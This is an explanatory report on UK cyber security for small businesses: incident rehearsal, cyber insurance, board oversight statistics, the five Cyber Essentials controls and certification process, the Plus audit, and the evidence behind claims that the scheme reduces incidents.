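UK data protection law gives a firm 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about a personal data breach that puts people at risk. Financial companies may also have to notify their own regulator. A small firm should not count on much direct help from the NCSC. Hundreds of thousands of businesses have a breach or attack every year, but Board Agenda's *Cybersecurity is a boardroom issue* (2025) reports that the NCSC dealt with 429 incidents that needed its support in the year to September 2025. It is safer to choose a specialist response company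 in advance from those the NCSC has approved.

### A rehearsal in a firm of 40 people

Suppose the directors of the kitchen wholesaler decided against the standby system and now want to know whether the firm could cope with five days' interruption. One afternoon the managing director, the finance director, the warehouse manager and the IT contractor spend three hours with the printed plan and no computers. The office manager reads out the events of an imaginary Monday, and the others say what they would do. The NCSC's free Exercise in a Box offers ready-made scenarios for these sessions.

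| Imaginary time | What happens | What the team decides | Weakness they discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Warehouse screens show a ransom demand instead of orders | The warehouse manager disconnects the network | Under the plan, only the managing director may do this, and she is on a flight |
| 08:00 | The contractor thinks the attackers can read company email | Staff switch to a messaging group on their own phones | The nine newest employees are not in the group |
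| 09:00 | Three drivers are waiting to load | The warehouse sends out the orders on Friday's printed lists | Customers' addresses exist only on the server |
| 10:00 | The insurer wants its own specialists to investigate | The contractor leaves the affected machines alone until they arrive | The policy number is in the finance director's email |
| 11:00 | The attackers ask for £60,000 and publish three payslips as proof | The managing director refuses to pay | The directors had never discussed ransoms |
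| 12:00 | Staff ask what else the attackers have | The finance director warns all employees and starts a report to the ICO, due by 07:00 on Thursday | Nobody knows what other personal data was on the server |
| 13:00 | The main backup is encrypted, but a disconnected copy from Thursday night is intact | The contractor will restore Thursday's copy, and staff will retype Friday's orders | The contractor has never restored the whole system, so "five days" is a guess |
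| 14:00 | Wages are due on Wednesday | The bank will repeat last month's payments, and the firm will correct them later | Only the finance director can authorise payments |
| 15:00 | A hotel chain asks whether its data is safe | The managing director tells customers what the firm knows so far | Two people would have given the hotel different answers |
| 16:00 | The contractor's staff offer to work all night | The managing director sends half of them home to sleep | The plan has no rota |

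The ransom decision follows official advice. Paying does not guarantee that a company gets its data back, and it makes another attack more likely, according to the NCSC's *Responding to a cyber incident*, a guide for chief executives. Outside experts should advise but leave the key decisions to the company's leaders. The NCSC also recommends telling the insurer, which may have its own preferred response companies. At noon the team had to consider only data protection law, because the government's planned duty to report ransomware would probably not apply to such a small firm.

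Most of the weaknesses cost almost nothing to fix. The firm can print the customer list every Friday, let a second person authorise payments and give the warehouse manager authority to disconnect the network. A trial restoration would take some of the contractor's time, but it could change the decision about the standby system. If the trial shows that recovery takes ten days, the standby would save nine days, or £90,000. It would then pay for itself if the yearly chance of an attack were above about 9%, less than half the original figure.

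A tabletop exercise can't reproduce the fear and exhaustion of a real attack. Board Agenda quotes someone who found a live attack more intense than anything they could have rehearsed, but still called the drills "invaluable". Exhaustion is also a practical problem. In a ransomware case that the NCSC describes, a large industrial company needed more than a week just to contain the attack, and brought in outsiders partly to avoid burning out its own teams.

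### What insurance pays for

Cyber insurance can cover some of the cost of disruption and help with the legal and regulatory consequences of an attack, according to the NCSC's toolkit for boards. Many of the insured organisations interviewed for DSIT valued the insurer's advice and support as well as the money. One large property company mentioned expertise, communications and legal assistance. A large transport company had chosen to spend money on faster recovery instead of insurance, because it thought getting back to work quickly was better than receiving a lump sum afterwards. The wholesaler could reasonably take the same view, since an insurance payout would not bring back customers who had gone elsewhere.

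A policy may also pay less than its owner expects. Many insurers are tightening their wording on notification, what counts as business interruption and minimum security standards, according to Insurance Business' *Executives put on notice as cyber failures hit pay and reputation*. The wholesaler could have trouble with a claim if it waited until Thursday to call the insurer, or if it had said on the application form that every account used MFA when some did not. Before buying, directors should ask whether the policy excludes attacks by foreign states and whether it covers ransoms. They should also ask whether it covers money that an employee is tricked into sending to a fraudster, because phishing is much more common than ransomware among small firms.

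In the 2025/26 survey, 47% of businesses had some cyber insurance, mostly as part of a wider policy, and only 10% had a dedicated policy. Another 22% did not know whether they were covered, even though Ipsos spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security in each business. When DSIT asked uninsured businesses why they had no cover, 39% said they had not been aware of cyber insurance and 19% said it was too expensive.

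The free cover comes with Cyber Essentials and includes a 24-hour emergency helpline, according to the UK government's page on its letter to small businesses. It has a turnover ceiling of £20 million and a limit on what it pays. Reports have put that limit at £25,000, but the government's page gives no figure, so a firm should confirm the amount before relying on it. A payout of £25,000 would cover most of the incidents in the survey, but not the wholesaler's, which would lose £50,000 of profit in five days, before paying for an investigation.

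### Uptake, and whether it reduces harm

Cyber security is a high priority for senior management in 72% of businesses, according to DSIT, but only 31% have a board member responsible for it and 25% have a formal incident response plan. The 72% figure is partly self-assessment, because in small firms a senior manager often answers the survey. The 31% figure probably makes neglect look slightly worse than it is, since some businesses have no board.

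| Share of businesses | Micro | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the governance code | 14% | 18% | 32% | 51% | 16% |
| Have a board member responsible for cyber security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% | 31% |
| Have a business continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% | 33% |
| Have a dedicated cyber insurance policy | 8% | 15% | 24% | 32% | 10% |

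Larger businesses are also more likely to have a formal incident response plan: 21% of micro businesses have one, compared with 57% of medium and 76% of large ones. Even among the medium-sized companies the government designed the code for, about two-thirds had never heard of it several months after it was published.

The share of businesses with a responsible board member fell from 38% in 2021 to 27% in the survey published in 2025. Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* suggested that boards might have come to see cyber security as a matter for all their members. The share rose to 31% in the latest survey, the first increase since 2021, and people Ipsos interviewed linked their boards' growing interest to the big attacks in the news. The April letter could not have contributed to the rise, because the survey ended four months earlier.

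By contrast, the share of medium-sized businesses that update senior managers on cyber security at least once a year fell from 78% to 70%. Only 57% do so at least every quarter, as the code recommends, compared with 81% of large businesses.

It is much harder to tell whether a board's attention reduces harm. Large businesses are more than twice as likely as micro businesses to have a responsible board member, but they also report far more attacks, more because of their size than their boards. Comparing firms of the same size would help, but some will have appointed a responsible director because of an attack, and firms with attentive boards probably also spend more on security. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow similar firms over time as some changed how their boards worked, whereas the survey takes a new snapshot each year.

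Experience also supports the ministers' advice. In its October 2025 letter, the UK government said that organisations recover better when they have planned for the worst and rehearsed, but it gave no figures. The industrial company in the NCSC's case had rehearsed a ransomware attack at both board and technical level. Its leaders were sure that this had helped, and they recovered without contacting the attackers. The attack still cost about £25 million, and nobody can know what it would have cost an unprepared company.

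Rehearsal can be justified partly without such comparisons, because an exercise reveals specific faults, such as a missing phone number or an untested backup, that would clearly make an attack worse. The benefit of putting a director in charge of cyber security is less certain, because it depends on what that director does.

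## The five Cyber Essentials controls and how certification works

Cyber Essentials certification is the second of the ministers' three steps. To get it, a business answers a detailed questionnaire about five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security update management, user access control and malware protection. Assessors from certification bodies mark the answers. IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, oversees those bodies.

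Version 3.3 of the requirements, the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), applies to every application opened from 27 April 2026, twelve days after the letter. The five controls stayed the same, but the NCSC defined cloud services for the first time. A business also now fails automatically if it does not use MFA on its cloud services or installs important updates late.

Businesses that had opened an application by 26 April got six months to finish it under the old version, according to IASME's *Important Update* (2026). A firm that opened one within eleven days of the letter could therefore still choose the easier marking. Because certificates last a year, some issued under the old rules will remain valid until October 2027. Until then, a customer who sees a certificate cannot assume that its holder passed the stricter test.

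### Which systems count

Suppose the twelve-person letting agency applies for a certificate before any attacker finds it. It must first decide the scope, meaning the computers, networks and online services the certificate will cover. It can certify the whole organisation or only part of it. It must separate any part it leaves out with a firewall or a VLAN, which divides one physical network into several, and justify the exclusion to the assessor. It can't leave out the devices its staff work on.

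It also cannot leave out cloud services. The NCSC defines these as services that run on shared infrastructure, are accessed over the internet through an account, and store or process the firm's data. The agency's email, accounts package and file storage all qualify. Its Facebook page does too, because IASME's *Cyber Essentials Self-Assessment Preparation Booklet* (2026), which contains the questionnaire, treats social media accounts as cloud services.

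With a service such as Microsoft 365 or Gmail, the provider normally runs the firewalls and installs the updates. The agency still has to manage its own user accounts, choose secure settings and check that the provider has committed to doing the rest.

Staff phones are in scope if they access company data, even when the employee owns the phone. A negotiator's personal phone is in scope if they read work email on it, but not if they use it only for calls, texts and login codes. Home routers are out of scope unless the agency supplied them, so each laptop needs its own software firewall.

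Two exclusions leave gaps. The first is the laptop of the agency's IT contractor. Any account that the agency owns and the contractor uses is in scope, but the contractor's own laptop is not, although the agency must still confirm that it is properly set up and that the contractor's service meets the controls. An attacker who takes over the laptop could reach the agency with the contractor's privileges, and the government worries most about this kind of attack through IT providers.

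The other gap is software written for one firm. The scheme covers commercial web applications, but not bespoke ones or custom additions to commercial ones. If a freelancer built the agency a website where tenants upload their passports, and a mistake in the code let any tenant open everybody else's, the agency could still get its certificate. The NCSC recommends careful development and testing for bespoke software and refers firms to a separate code of practice. The exclusion becomes more serious if Carlini and colleagues are right that AI makes obscure programs worth attacking, since programs used by only one firm are among the most obscure.

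### Firewalls and secure configuration

A firewall filters the traffic between a network or device and the internet. Every device in scope must have one, and it must block unauthenticated inbound connections by default. If the agency adds a rule to allow inbound connections, an authorised person must approve it and record the business reason, and the agency must remove the rule once it no longer needs it.

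The agency must also change the router's default administrator password or switch off remote administration. According to IASME, a password the supplier set individually for each router still counts as a default. Nobody should be able to reach the firewall's settings from the internet without a documented business need. If there is one, the agency must protect the settings with MFA, or with well-managed passwords and a short list of permitted internet addresses.

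This control works at the start of an attack. A criminal who scans the internet finds fewer services to try, and can't log in to the router with a password from its manual. But a firewall still lets through any traffic its owner has allowed. The agency's staff connect to the office server from home, so the device that links them has to be reachable from the internet, and in the original example the attacker got in through a flaw in that device. Phishing emails also get through, because they arrive by the same route as every other email.

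Secure configuration means removing what the business doesn't use and changing unsafe settings on the rest. New computers often come with spare accounts, unwanted programs and well-known passwords. The agency has to remove the accounts and programs, change the passwords, and turn off any feature that runs a file without asking the user. An attacker then has fewer ways in and, once inside, fewer accounts and programs to misuse. Secure configuration can't remove a flaw in software that the agency needs every day.

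Devices must also lock, and a PIN or password that only unlocks a device needs at least six characters. Where its maker allows a choice, the device must also resist guessing, either by locking after no more than 10 wrong attempts or by making the user wait longer after each failure and allowing no more than 10 guesses in five minutes.

Simple arithmetic shows why six digits are enough here. There are a million possible six-digit PINs, so ten guesses at a random one succeed once in 100,000 tries. Even at a steady 10 guesses every five minutes, working through all of them would take 347 days:

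1,000,000 ÷ 2,880 guesses a day ≈ 347 days

People don't choose PINs at random, of course, and a thief would start with birthdays and 123456.

### Security updates within 14 days

The agency may use only licensed software that the supplier still supports with regular security fixes. When support ends, it has to remove the software or move it to a separate part of the network with no traffic to or from the internet. It must turn on automatic updates wherever they exist.

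For serious vulnerabilities there is a deadline. The agency has to install an update within 14 days of its release if any of the following applies:

- the supplier describes a vulnerability that the update fixes as "critical" or "high risk";
- a vulnerability has a base score of 7 or more under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10;
- the supplier gives no details of how severe the vulnerabilities are.

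Suppose a supplier releases one update on 1 June that fixes three flaws, with scores of 4.3, 5.1 and 7.5. The agency has until 15 June to install it, because the deadline applies to the whole update if even one of the flaws is serious. If the highest score were 6.9 and the supplier rated that flaw as medium, the deadline would not apply, although the NCSC strongly recommends installing every update within 14 days.

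The rule covers phones, routers, firewalls, web browsers and browser extensions as well as computers. If a supplier tells customers to fix a flaw by changing a setting or running a script, the agency must do that within 14 days too. Automatic updates won't make these changes, so someone at the agency has to read the supplier's notices.

Of the five controls, this one would most clearly have stopped the original attack on the agency. It blocks attackers before they can use an exploit for a known vulnerability. If the exploit runs on a machine already inside the network, the control also makes it harder for the attacker to reach other machines.

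Several kinds of attack can succeed even when a firm meets the 14-day deadline for installing fixes. The deadline runs from when the supplier releases a fix, so it gives no protection from a flaw that only the attacker knows about. A firm that takes the full 14 days is also exposed to anyone who writes an exploit sooner. A CVSS base score measures how bad a flaw could be in principle, not whether criminals are using it. Ransomware gangs could be widely using a flaw with a score of 6.5, and there would still be no compulsory deadline for fixing it unless the supplier had rated it as more serious.

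The NCSC says 14 days is reasonable because a longer period would be a serious security risk and a shorter one might not be practical.

### Accounts, passwords and MFA

User access control is mainly meant to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen password. Each member of staff must have a personal login, with access only to what the job requires. The agency needs a process for approving new accounts and must close people's accounts when they leave.

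Anyone who installs software or changes important settings must have a separate administrator account for that work and must not use it for email or browsing. This limits the damage if an attacker gets in, because a harmful program usually has the same powers as the account that opened it. If the office manager opens an infected attachment from an ordinary account, the program may be able to encrypt only the manager's files and some shared folders. From an administrator account, it could encrypt the whole network.

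For passwords, a firm can choose between three minimum standards:

- 8 characters if the login also uses MFA;
- 8 characters if the system automatically blocks common passwords;
- 12 characters otherwise.

The system must not set a maximum password length. It must also protect against guessing, through MFA or the same limits on attempts that apply to PINs. The NCSC tells firms not to make staff change passwords regularly or include particular types of character. Both practices are still common in offices and encourage predictable choices, such as "Summer2026!" followed by "Autumn2026!".

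MFA is compulsory for all users, including administrators, on every cloud service that offers it. This applies even when the supplier charges extra, as IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025) warned six months in advance. If a service has no MFA but the business can link it to a Microsoft or Google login that does, it must set up the link. A business can still use a service that offers neither option, and lists it in the questionnaire. A firm could therefore avoid MFA by switching to such a service and remain certified.

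The automatic failure covers only cloud services. For a server that the agency runs itself and opens to the internet, such as the one its home workers connect to, the questionnaire accepts either MFA or a 12-character password with protection against guessing. The NCSC still says firms should always use MFA on accounts reachable from the internet. A director who hears that Cyber Essentials "requires MFA" might wrongly assume that the certificate guarantees MFA on that server.

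MFA would have kept the criminal out of the office manager's email, but it doesn't stop every attack on a login. A criminal can send an employee to a fake login page, collect both the password and the code from the employee's phone, and enter them on the real site within seconds. The NCSC accepts codes by text message because any MFA is much better than none, but it prefers stronger methods where they are available. It also encourages passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key. A passkey works only on the site it was made for, so a fake page can't collect it.

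No form of MFA helps if an employee logs in properly and then pays a false invoice.

### Malware protection

Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware. Each device in scope must have at least one of two defences. On Windows and Mac computers, a firm can use anti-malware software, which must be kept up to date, stop harmful programs from running and block connections to harmful websites. IASME accepts free products, including the one built into Windows. The other option, usually used for phones, is to allow only approved applications that carry a valid digital signature from their maker. The firm must keep a list of approved applications.

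This control acts after something harmful has reached the device but before it runs. Anti-malware software is good at recognising programs its maker has seen before and programs that behave like them, but it is less reliable against a program written for a single attack. A list of approved applications is stricter because it also blocks unfamiliar programs, but it takes more work and staff may resent it. Neither defence stops an attacker who needs no malware, such as the criminal who wrote to the agency's tenants from the manager's account using only a password and an ordinary email service.

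### From questionnaire to certificate

According to IASME's *Preview the Self-Assessment questions for Cyber Essentials*, the agency can download the questions for free and prepare its answers before it pays for access to the online portal. It lists its devices (with their makes and operating systems), network equipment and cloud services, and answers questions on each control. Some questions need only a yes or no, while others need a description, such as how the agency removes the accounts of people who have left. One question asks whether the agency has joined Early Warning, the service in the ministers' third step.

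A board member, the owner or someone equivalent must approve the answers. Since April, that person has also had to acknowledge that the organisation is responsible for keeping all the controls in place until the certificate expires. An assessor then marks the answers and may ask for evidence, but doesn't normally inspect the computers at this level. The certificate therefore depends heavily on whether the person answering knows the systems and tells the truth.

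A firm fails automatically, whatever its other answers, if it has not turned on MFA for all users and administrators of cloud services that offer it. It also fails if it doesn't install every high-risk or critical update within 14 days. One question covers updates for operating systems, routers and firewalls, and another covers applications.

IASME tells applicants that they must meet the deadline for installing updates "in all circumstances", and that a firm which can't do so at all times doesn't comply. Yet Cyber Essentials is a "point in time" assessment, which IASME has clarified means the date of the certificate. A firm that has just caught up after months of neglect may have no missing updates on that date, but it should answer yes to the updates question only if it has also changed how it handles them.

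It is unclear whether a firm can correct an automatic failure and resubmit. IASME has generally given firms two working days to correct simple problems and resubmit without charge, after which they must apply and pay again. URM Consulting's *What happens if you do not pass Cyber Essentials assessment?* describes the same rule. But TechRadar's *Cyber Essentials update could put your public sector contracts at risk* reported that a firm failing on MFA would get no second chance in that certification cycle. URM carries out assessments, so its account of the general rule deserves more weight, but the rule may not cover the new automatic failures. The safe course is to check MFA on every service before submitting.

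The certificate is valid for 12 months from the day the assessor finishes marking, according to IASME's *How to recertify to Cyber Essentials*. To recertify, the firm then has to answer the current version of the questions. In the meantime, IASME can check the assessor's work. Under its rules for certification bodies (IASME, 2026), it can revoke a certificate if the holder turns out not to meet the requirements and doesn't fix the problem.

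### The letting agency applies

The agency's director and the IT contractor spend a morning listing everything the firm uses. They find ten Windows 11 laptops, two older desktops, twelve staff phones, the office server, a router, the device for home workers and five cloud services. The director had expected the list to be half as long. The table shows the faults they discover.

| Item | Fault | Effect on the application | Remedy |
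|---|---|---|---|
| Device for home workers | A critical update came out 40 days ago and nobody installed it | Automatic failure | Install it, turn on automatic updates and make one person responsible for checking |
| Microsoft 365 | Three of the twelve staff have not set up MFA | Automatic failure | Turn it on for everyone |
| Accounts package | MFA comes only with a dearer subscription | Automatic failure | Pay for it or change supplier |
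| Facebook page | Four people share one login without MFA | Automatic failure, and a breach of the ban on shared accounts | Give each person a separate login with MFA |
| Two desktops | They run Windows 10 without Microsoft's paid or free extended updates | No certificate while they remain in use | Enrol them in the extended update programme or replace them |
| A negotiator's own phone | It runs Android 12, which no longer gets regular security updates | No certificate while it reaches company data | Replace it, or use it only for calls, texts and login codes |
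| Router | It still has the password on its label | Breaks a firewall requirement | Choose a new password of at least 12 characters |
| Director's laptop | The director reads email from an administrator account | Breaks an access requirement | Create an ordinary account for daily work |
| Office server | An employee who left in March can still log in | Breaks an access requirement | Close the account and add this step to the leaving procedure |

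Most of the remedies take minutes. Replacing the desktops and changing the accounts package could each take weeks, too long for the two working days allowed after a failed assessment. Ministers described certification as "neither expensive nor difficult", which is fair of the technical work at an agency like this one, provided somebody competent makes the list. Finding everything is the difficult part, because the faults tend to be in things that nobody thinks of as IT, such as the Facebook page and the negotiator's phone.

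Suppose the agency corrects all nine faults, the director signs the declaration and the assessor issues a certificate on 1 December 2026. In February 2027 the maker of another employee's phone stops supporting it. The certificate remains valid because the phone was supported when the certificate was issued. But the director has accepted responsibility for keeping the controls in place, so the agency should replace the phone or cut off its access to company data. If the agency does neither, no routine check will detect the problem before it renews its certificate in December 2027.

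Meeting the certificate's requirements would have made the original attack much harder, but an attacker with an exploit for an unknown flaw in the device for home workers could still have reached the server.

### The audit for Cyber Essentials Plus

Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five controls, but an assessor tests them on the firm's own systems. The firm must first complete the basic questionnaire, then pass the audit within three months of the basic certificate. Since April, it has not been able to change its questionnaire answers after seeing the audit results.

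The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Plus Test Specification v3.2*, the version from April 2025, sets out five tests:

1. The assessor scans the firm's internet addresses from outside for weak points.
2. The assessor scans a sample of computers, phones and servers from the inside. The firm fails if a serious vulnerability remains on any of them more than 14 days after a fix came out.
3. The assessor sends harmless test files by email and offers others for download, to see whether the device blocks them or at least warns the user. For some products the assessor checks the software's logs and settings instead.
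4. Staff log in to cloud services from an unfamiliar device or a private browser window, and the service must ask for a second kind of proof.
5. Staff try to carry out an administrator's task from their ordinary accounts, and the computer must demand a separate login.

One failed test normally fails the whole audit. The company running the scheme can make an exception for marginal faults in fewer than 5% of the tests, if they don't point to a wider problem. For the letting agency, the second and fifth tests would be the most useful, because they would show whether the contractor had installed the updates and whether the director had stopped using the administrator account. The questionnaire relies on their word for both.

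The audit has a limited aim. Its external scan, for example, tests whether an opportunist on the internet could get in with "typical low-skill methods". Passing it is little evidence that the firm could stop a skilled attacker who targets it, or an unskilled one using an AI model that can do skilled work.

A weakness in the second test led to a new rule in 2026. When an assessor found missing updates, the firm could install them and ask for a retest. IASME discovered that a small number of organisations had updated only the devices in the sample. They passed, although most of their computers could still have had the same flaws.

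The assessor now retests the original devices and also tests a new random sample. According to *Cyber Essentials Plus* (2026) from Jisc, the technology body for British universities and colleges, the firm must apply the missing updates to every device in scope, not just those in the first sample. It gets 72 hours' notice of the second test, and all testing must finish within 30 days. If the second sample has the same vulnerabilities as the first, the firm fails Plus and loses its basic certificate. If the vulnerabilities are different, it may still pass, with a written warning.

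How well this works depends on how many devices the firm has left unpatched. Imagine a company with 60 laptops, all missing the same update, whose assessor tests six at a time. Under the old rule it could update six and pass with 54 still vulnerable. Under the new one, the assessor tests six of the other 54:

| Laptops still missing the update | Chance that the second sample finds at least one |
|---|---|
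| All 54 | 100% |
| 27 of 54 | 99% |
| 5 of 54 | 46% |

The rule is therefore very good at catching a firm that games the test but only moderately good at catching one that overlooked a few machines. That seems the right priority, since the firm that cheats is the greater danger to customers who rely on the certificate. If only a few devices are in scope, the assessor should test all those not in the first sample. Every laptop in a twelve-person firm would be tested, so the smallest firms face the most thorough check.

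According to Jisc, a firm that refuses to hand over devices for the second sample fails Plus but keeps its basic certificate, while a firm that cooperates and turns out to have the same flaws loses both. A company that knows it has not updated its other laptops would therefore do better to refuse, and could keep showing customers a certificate based on its statement that it installs updates for serious flaws within 14 days. IASME could close this loophole by treating a refusal like a failed second test.

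### The missing requirement for backups

Kendall and Jarvis introduced Cyber Essentials by naming three simple weaknesses behind most successful attacks: "outdated software, weak passwords, missing backups". The scheme's rules on updates address the first, and its rules on passwords and MFA address the second. The NCSC highly recommends backing up data, but says it "is not a technical requirement of Cyber Essentials".

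In version 3.3, the NCSC moved its advice on backups closer to the front of the document. IASME said this was meant to emphasise how backups help an organisation recover quickly. The new position may get more people to read the advice, but an applicant with no backups can still pass.

Leaving backups out makes some sense, because the five controls are mainly there to keep attackers out or limit what they can do, whereas a backup helps a firm recover afterwards. In the ministers' letter, backups would have fitted better under the first step, with planning and rehearsal. A questionnaire is also a poor way to check whether a backup works, since the only real proof is to restore from it. Even so, a question about whether the firm keeps a disconnected copy would be no harder to answer than many already in the booklet, and adding it would make the certificate match what ministers told businesses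 about it.

The letting agency, for example, has corrected every fault in the table and holds a valid certificate, but its only backup is still on the office server, where an attacker could delete it.

Backups are inexpensive for a firm of this size. The NCSC suggests turning on automatic backups to cloud storage, or copying files to an external drive and then unplugging it. The new rules treat cloud storage as a cloud service, so the firm must protect it with MFA if the provider offers it. This makes it harder for someone with a stolen password to delete the copies.

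## How well Cyber Essentials works and how many businesses have it

Kendall and Jarvis encouraged businesses to get the certificate, claiming that certified organisations are significantly less likely to suffer a damaging cyber incident and that certification is neither expensive nor difficult for most businesses. The first claim is probably true, but nobody knows how big the difference is. The second is fair about the fee, but the fee may be the smaller part of the cost.

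### Where the 92% comes from

The government's main evidence that Cyber Essentials works is an insurance statistic. In her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. She also said the government could now prove that the scheme improved security.

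A few weeks later, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, said the statistic came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. AIG UK underwrites this policy and the broker Sutcliffe & Co runs it, according to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*. The policy's turnover limit excludes large companies, so the statistic is of very little use to them.

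Neither Clark nor Anne W gave the years of the data or the number of claims. The same percentage appears in IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, so the claims behind it date from 2024 at the latest. Yet in February 2026 DSIT's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* described it as a result from "last year". Unless the percentage for 2025 was exactly the same, DSIT presented an old figure as a new one.

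An earlier version of the statistic has a clearer comparison group. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites an NCSC finding, from claims made in 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. If the 92% rests on the same comparison, the uncertified firms presumably paid for the policy. Firms that pay for cyber insurance may expect to need it and will probably remember they have it, while firms that got it free by opting in on a form may forget. Certified firms could then make fewer claims even if their security were no better.

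The figure has also risen quickly. NCSC (2022) put the difference at 60% for small and medium-sized businesses, and the later figures were 80% and then 92%. The scheme may have become more effective, or the insurer may have compared different groups, but a change of only a few claims could also explain the rise. Suppose the certified firms would have made 25 claims in a year at the uncertified firms' rate. The difference would be 60% if they actually made ten claims, 80% if they made five and 92% if they made two.

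### Careful firms and careless ones

A bigger problem is that careful firms are more likely to choose to certify, and they would probably have fewer incidents anyway. The invented figures below show how much this can matter. In them, certification halves every firm's risk of a claim, from 0.4% to 0.2% a year for careful firms and from 4% to 2% for careless ones.

| Illustrative example | 10,000 certified firms | 10,000 uncertified firms |
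|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 9,500 | 1,000 |
| Their claims | 19 | 4 |
| Careless firms | 500 | 9,000 |
| Their claims | 10 | 360 |
| All claims | 29 | 364 |

Certified firms made 92% fewer insurance claims than uncertified firms, although the certificate only halves the risk. Without the certificate, they would have made 58 claims, still 84% fewer than the uncertified firms.

The example assumes a large difference between firms, with careless ones ten times as likely to claim as careful ones. If they were only twice as likely, the choice of who certifies could explain a gap of at most 50%, and the certificate itself would have to cut claims by at least 84% to bring the gap to 92%. A gap that wide is therefore some evidence that the certificate reduces claims, provided the insurer compared like with like.

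The evidence is mixed on how far Cyber Essentials attracts firms that are already cautious. In DSIT's evaluation, 35% of users said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it, which has little to do with caution. But users also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the certificate.

The wealth manager St James's Place requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner firms, so its results don't cover only the careful firms that would have chosen to certify. IASME quotes the company as reporting about 80% fewer security incidents. That figure would also include the effects of any other changes the network made at the same time.

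### The 2024 evaluation

DSIT's evaluation is the main study of the scheme so far. Between October and December 2023, the consultancy Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. It also interviewed 33 of the current and former certificate holders in depth.

| Users' opinions of the scheme | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Confident that the controls improve protection against common threats | 82% |
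| Confident that the controls reduce the organisation's own risks | 80% |
| Confident that the controls reduce risks in the supply chain | 51% |
| The scheme improved their understanding of cyber risks | 85% |
| The scheme made them more confident of being protected in an attack | 91% |

These are all opinions. Pye Tait did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and victims may not want to disclose them. The closest it came was asking users whether they had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk. Only 8% had, while 57% found it too hard to judge.

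The users' opinions came from a sample that was not random. Certification bodies and IASME sent out the survey link, and organisations that liked the scheme may have been keener to answer. Only 6% of the organisations that Pye Tait telephoned for the comparison group took part. Those that had never certified were about as confident in their understanding of cyber security as the users were. DSIT suspected overconfidence, and some users said in interviews that certification had shown them gaps they hadn't known about. But if organisations can't judge their own security well, the 82% is also weak evidence that the controls work.

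Pye Tait had considered a better design, questioning organisations before they certified and again at least a year later, but it chose the comparison group partly because that was quicker.

### Tests against known flaws

In 2015, Such and colleagues assessed whether the five controls would mitigate 200 real vulnerabilities from a public catalogue. According to DSIT's evaluation, the controls mitigated 99% of them, and none were mitigated without the controls. The evaluation says elsewhere that the controls "stop up to 99%". But according to *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), the controls completely mitigated only 131 of the 200, or about 66%. The 99% presumably includes vulnerabilities that the controls only partly mitigate, for example by limiting what an attacker can do after exploiting one.

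A second study by Such and colleagues, from 2019, supports that reading. It covered 20 small and medium-sized firms and found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of them. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these, partly mitigated 29% and left two (1.5%) unmitigated.

Fully mitigating about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities is a good result for five basic measures, but these studies make the scheme look more effective than it is. They assume that firms apply the controls properly all year. They use published vulnerabilities, which usually have a fix, so a scheme that makes firms install fixes will do well against them. The studies also count software flaws, whereas most incidents that firms report are phishing, which the controls only partly address.

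Anne W recalls that the NCSC's forerunner, CESG, examined attacks on several large organisations before the scheme began in 2014, and concluded that at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. This is a good reason for choosing those controls, but weaker evidence that they work elsewhere, because CESG picked them with those attacks in mind.

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* reassessed how well the controls work because the threats had changed since 2015. It proposed widening the definition of controls to include ways of recovering from an attack, such as backups, which the certificate still leaves out.

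### How many businesses have a certificate

The latest official total, reported by DCMS in September 2026, is 61,430 certificates awarded in the year to 30 June, made up of 46,245 at the basic level and 15,185 for Plus. Plus holders are counted at both levels, so 46,245 is the better count of holders.

Even this count slightly overstates the number of organisations, because one organisation can hold several certificates for different parts of its business. The difference is probably small. IASME counted 31,294 separate certified organisations in the year to February 2024 and issued roughly 32,900 basic certificates in the year to June 2024.

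The UK has about 5.5 million private businesses, but only 1.4 million of them employ anyone. Certificates amount to 0.8% of all businesses and 3.3% of those with employees. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) breaks the second figure down by size:

| Size of business | Basic certificates, year to June 2026 | Also have Plus | Share of businesses with employees | Share a year earlier |
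|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 16,555 | 4,555 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Small | 16,237 | 4,801 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Medium | 9,151 | 3,679 | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| Large | 4,302 | 2,150 | 51.6% | 45.6% |
| All | 46,245 | 15,185 | 3.3% | 2.7% |

CyberSmart's share for large businesses is too high because CyberSmart included certificates held by universities, charities and public bodies but divided the total by the number of private businesses alone. DSIT's evaluation gives 10,895 large organisations of every kind in 2023, compared with CyberSmart's 8,335 private ones. Dividing by DSIT's number shows that about 39% of large organisations have a certificate. The correction makes little difference to the share for small firms, very few of which have one.

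In the summer of 2025, 30% of businesses in a government survey said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, up from 23% a year earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Government wages cyber campaign as half the UK’s SMEs are breached* (2026). The figure is this high because the survey included only medium and large businesses. Certificates in those two groups were equivalent to about 25% of businesses at the time, so the survey result is only slightly higher than the official figure.

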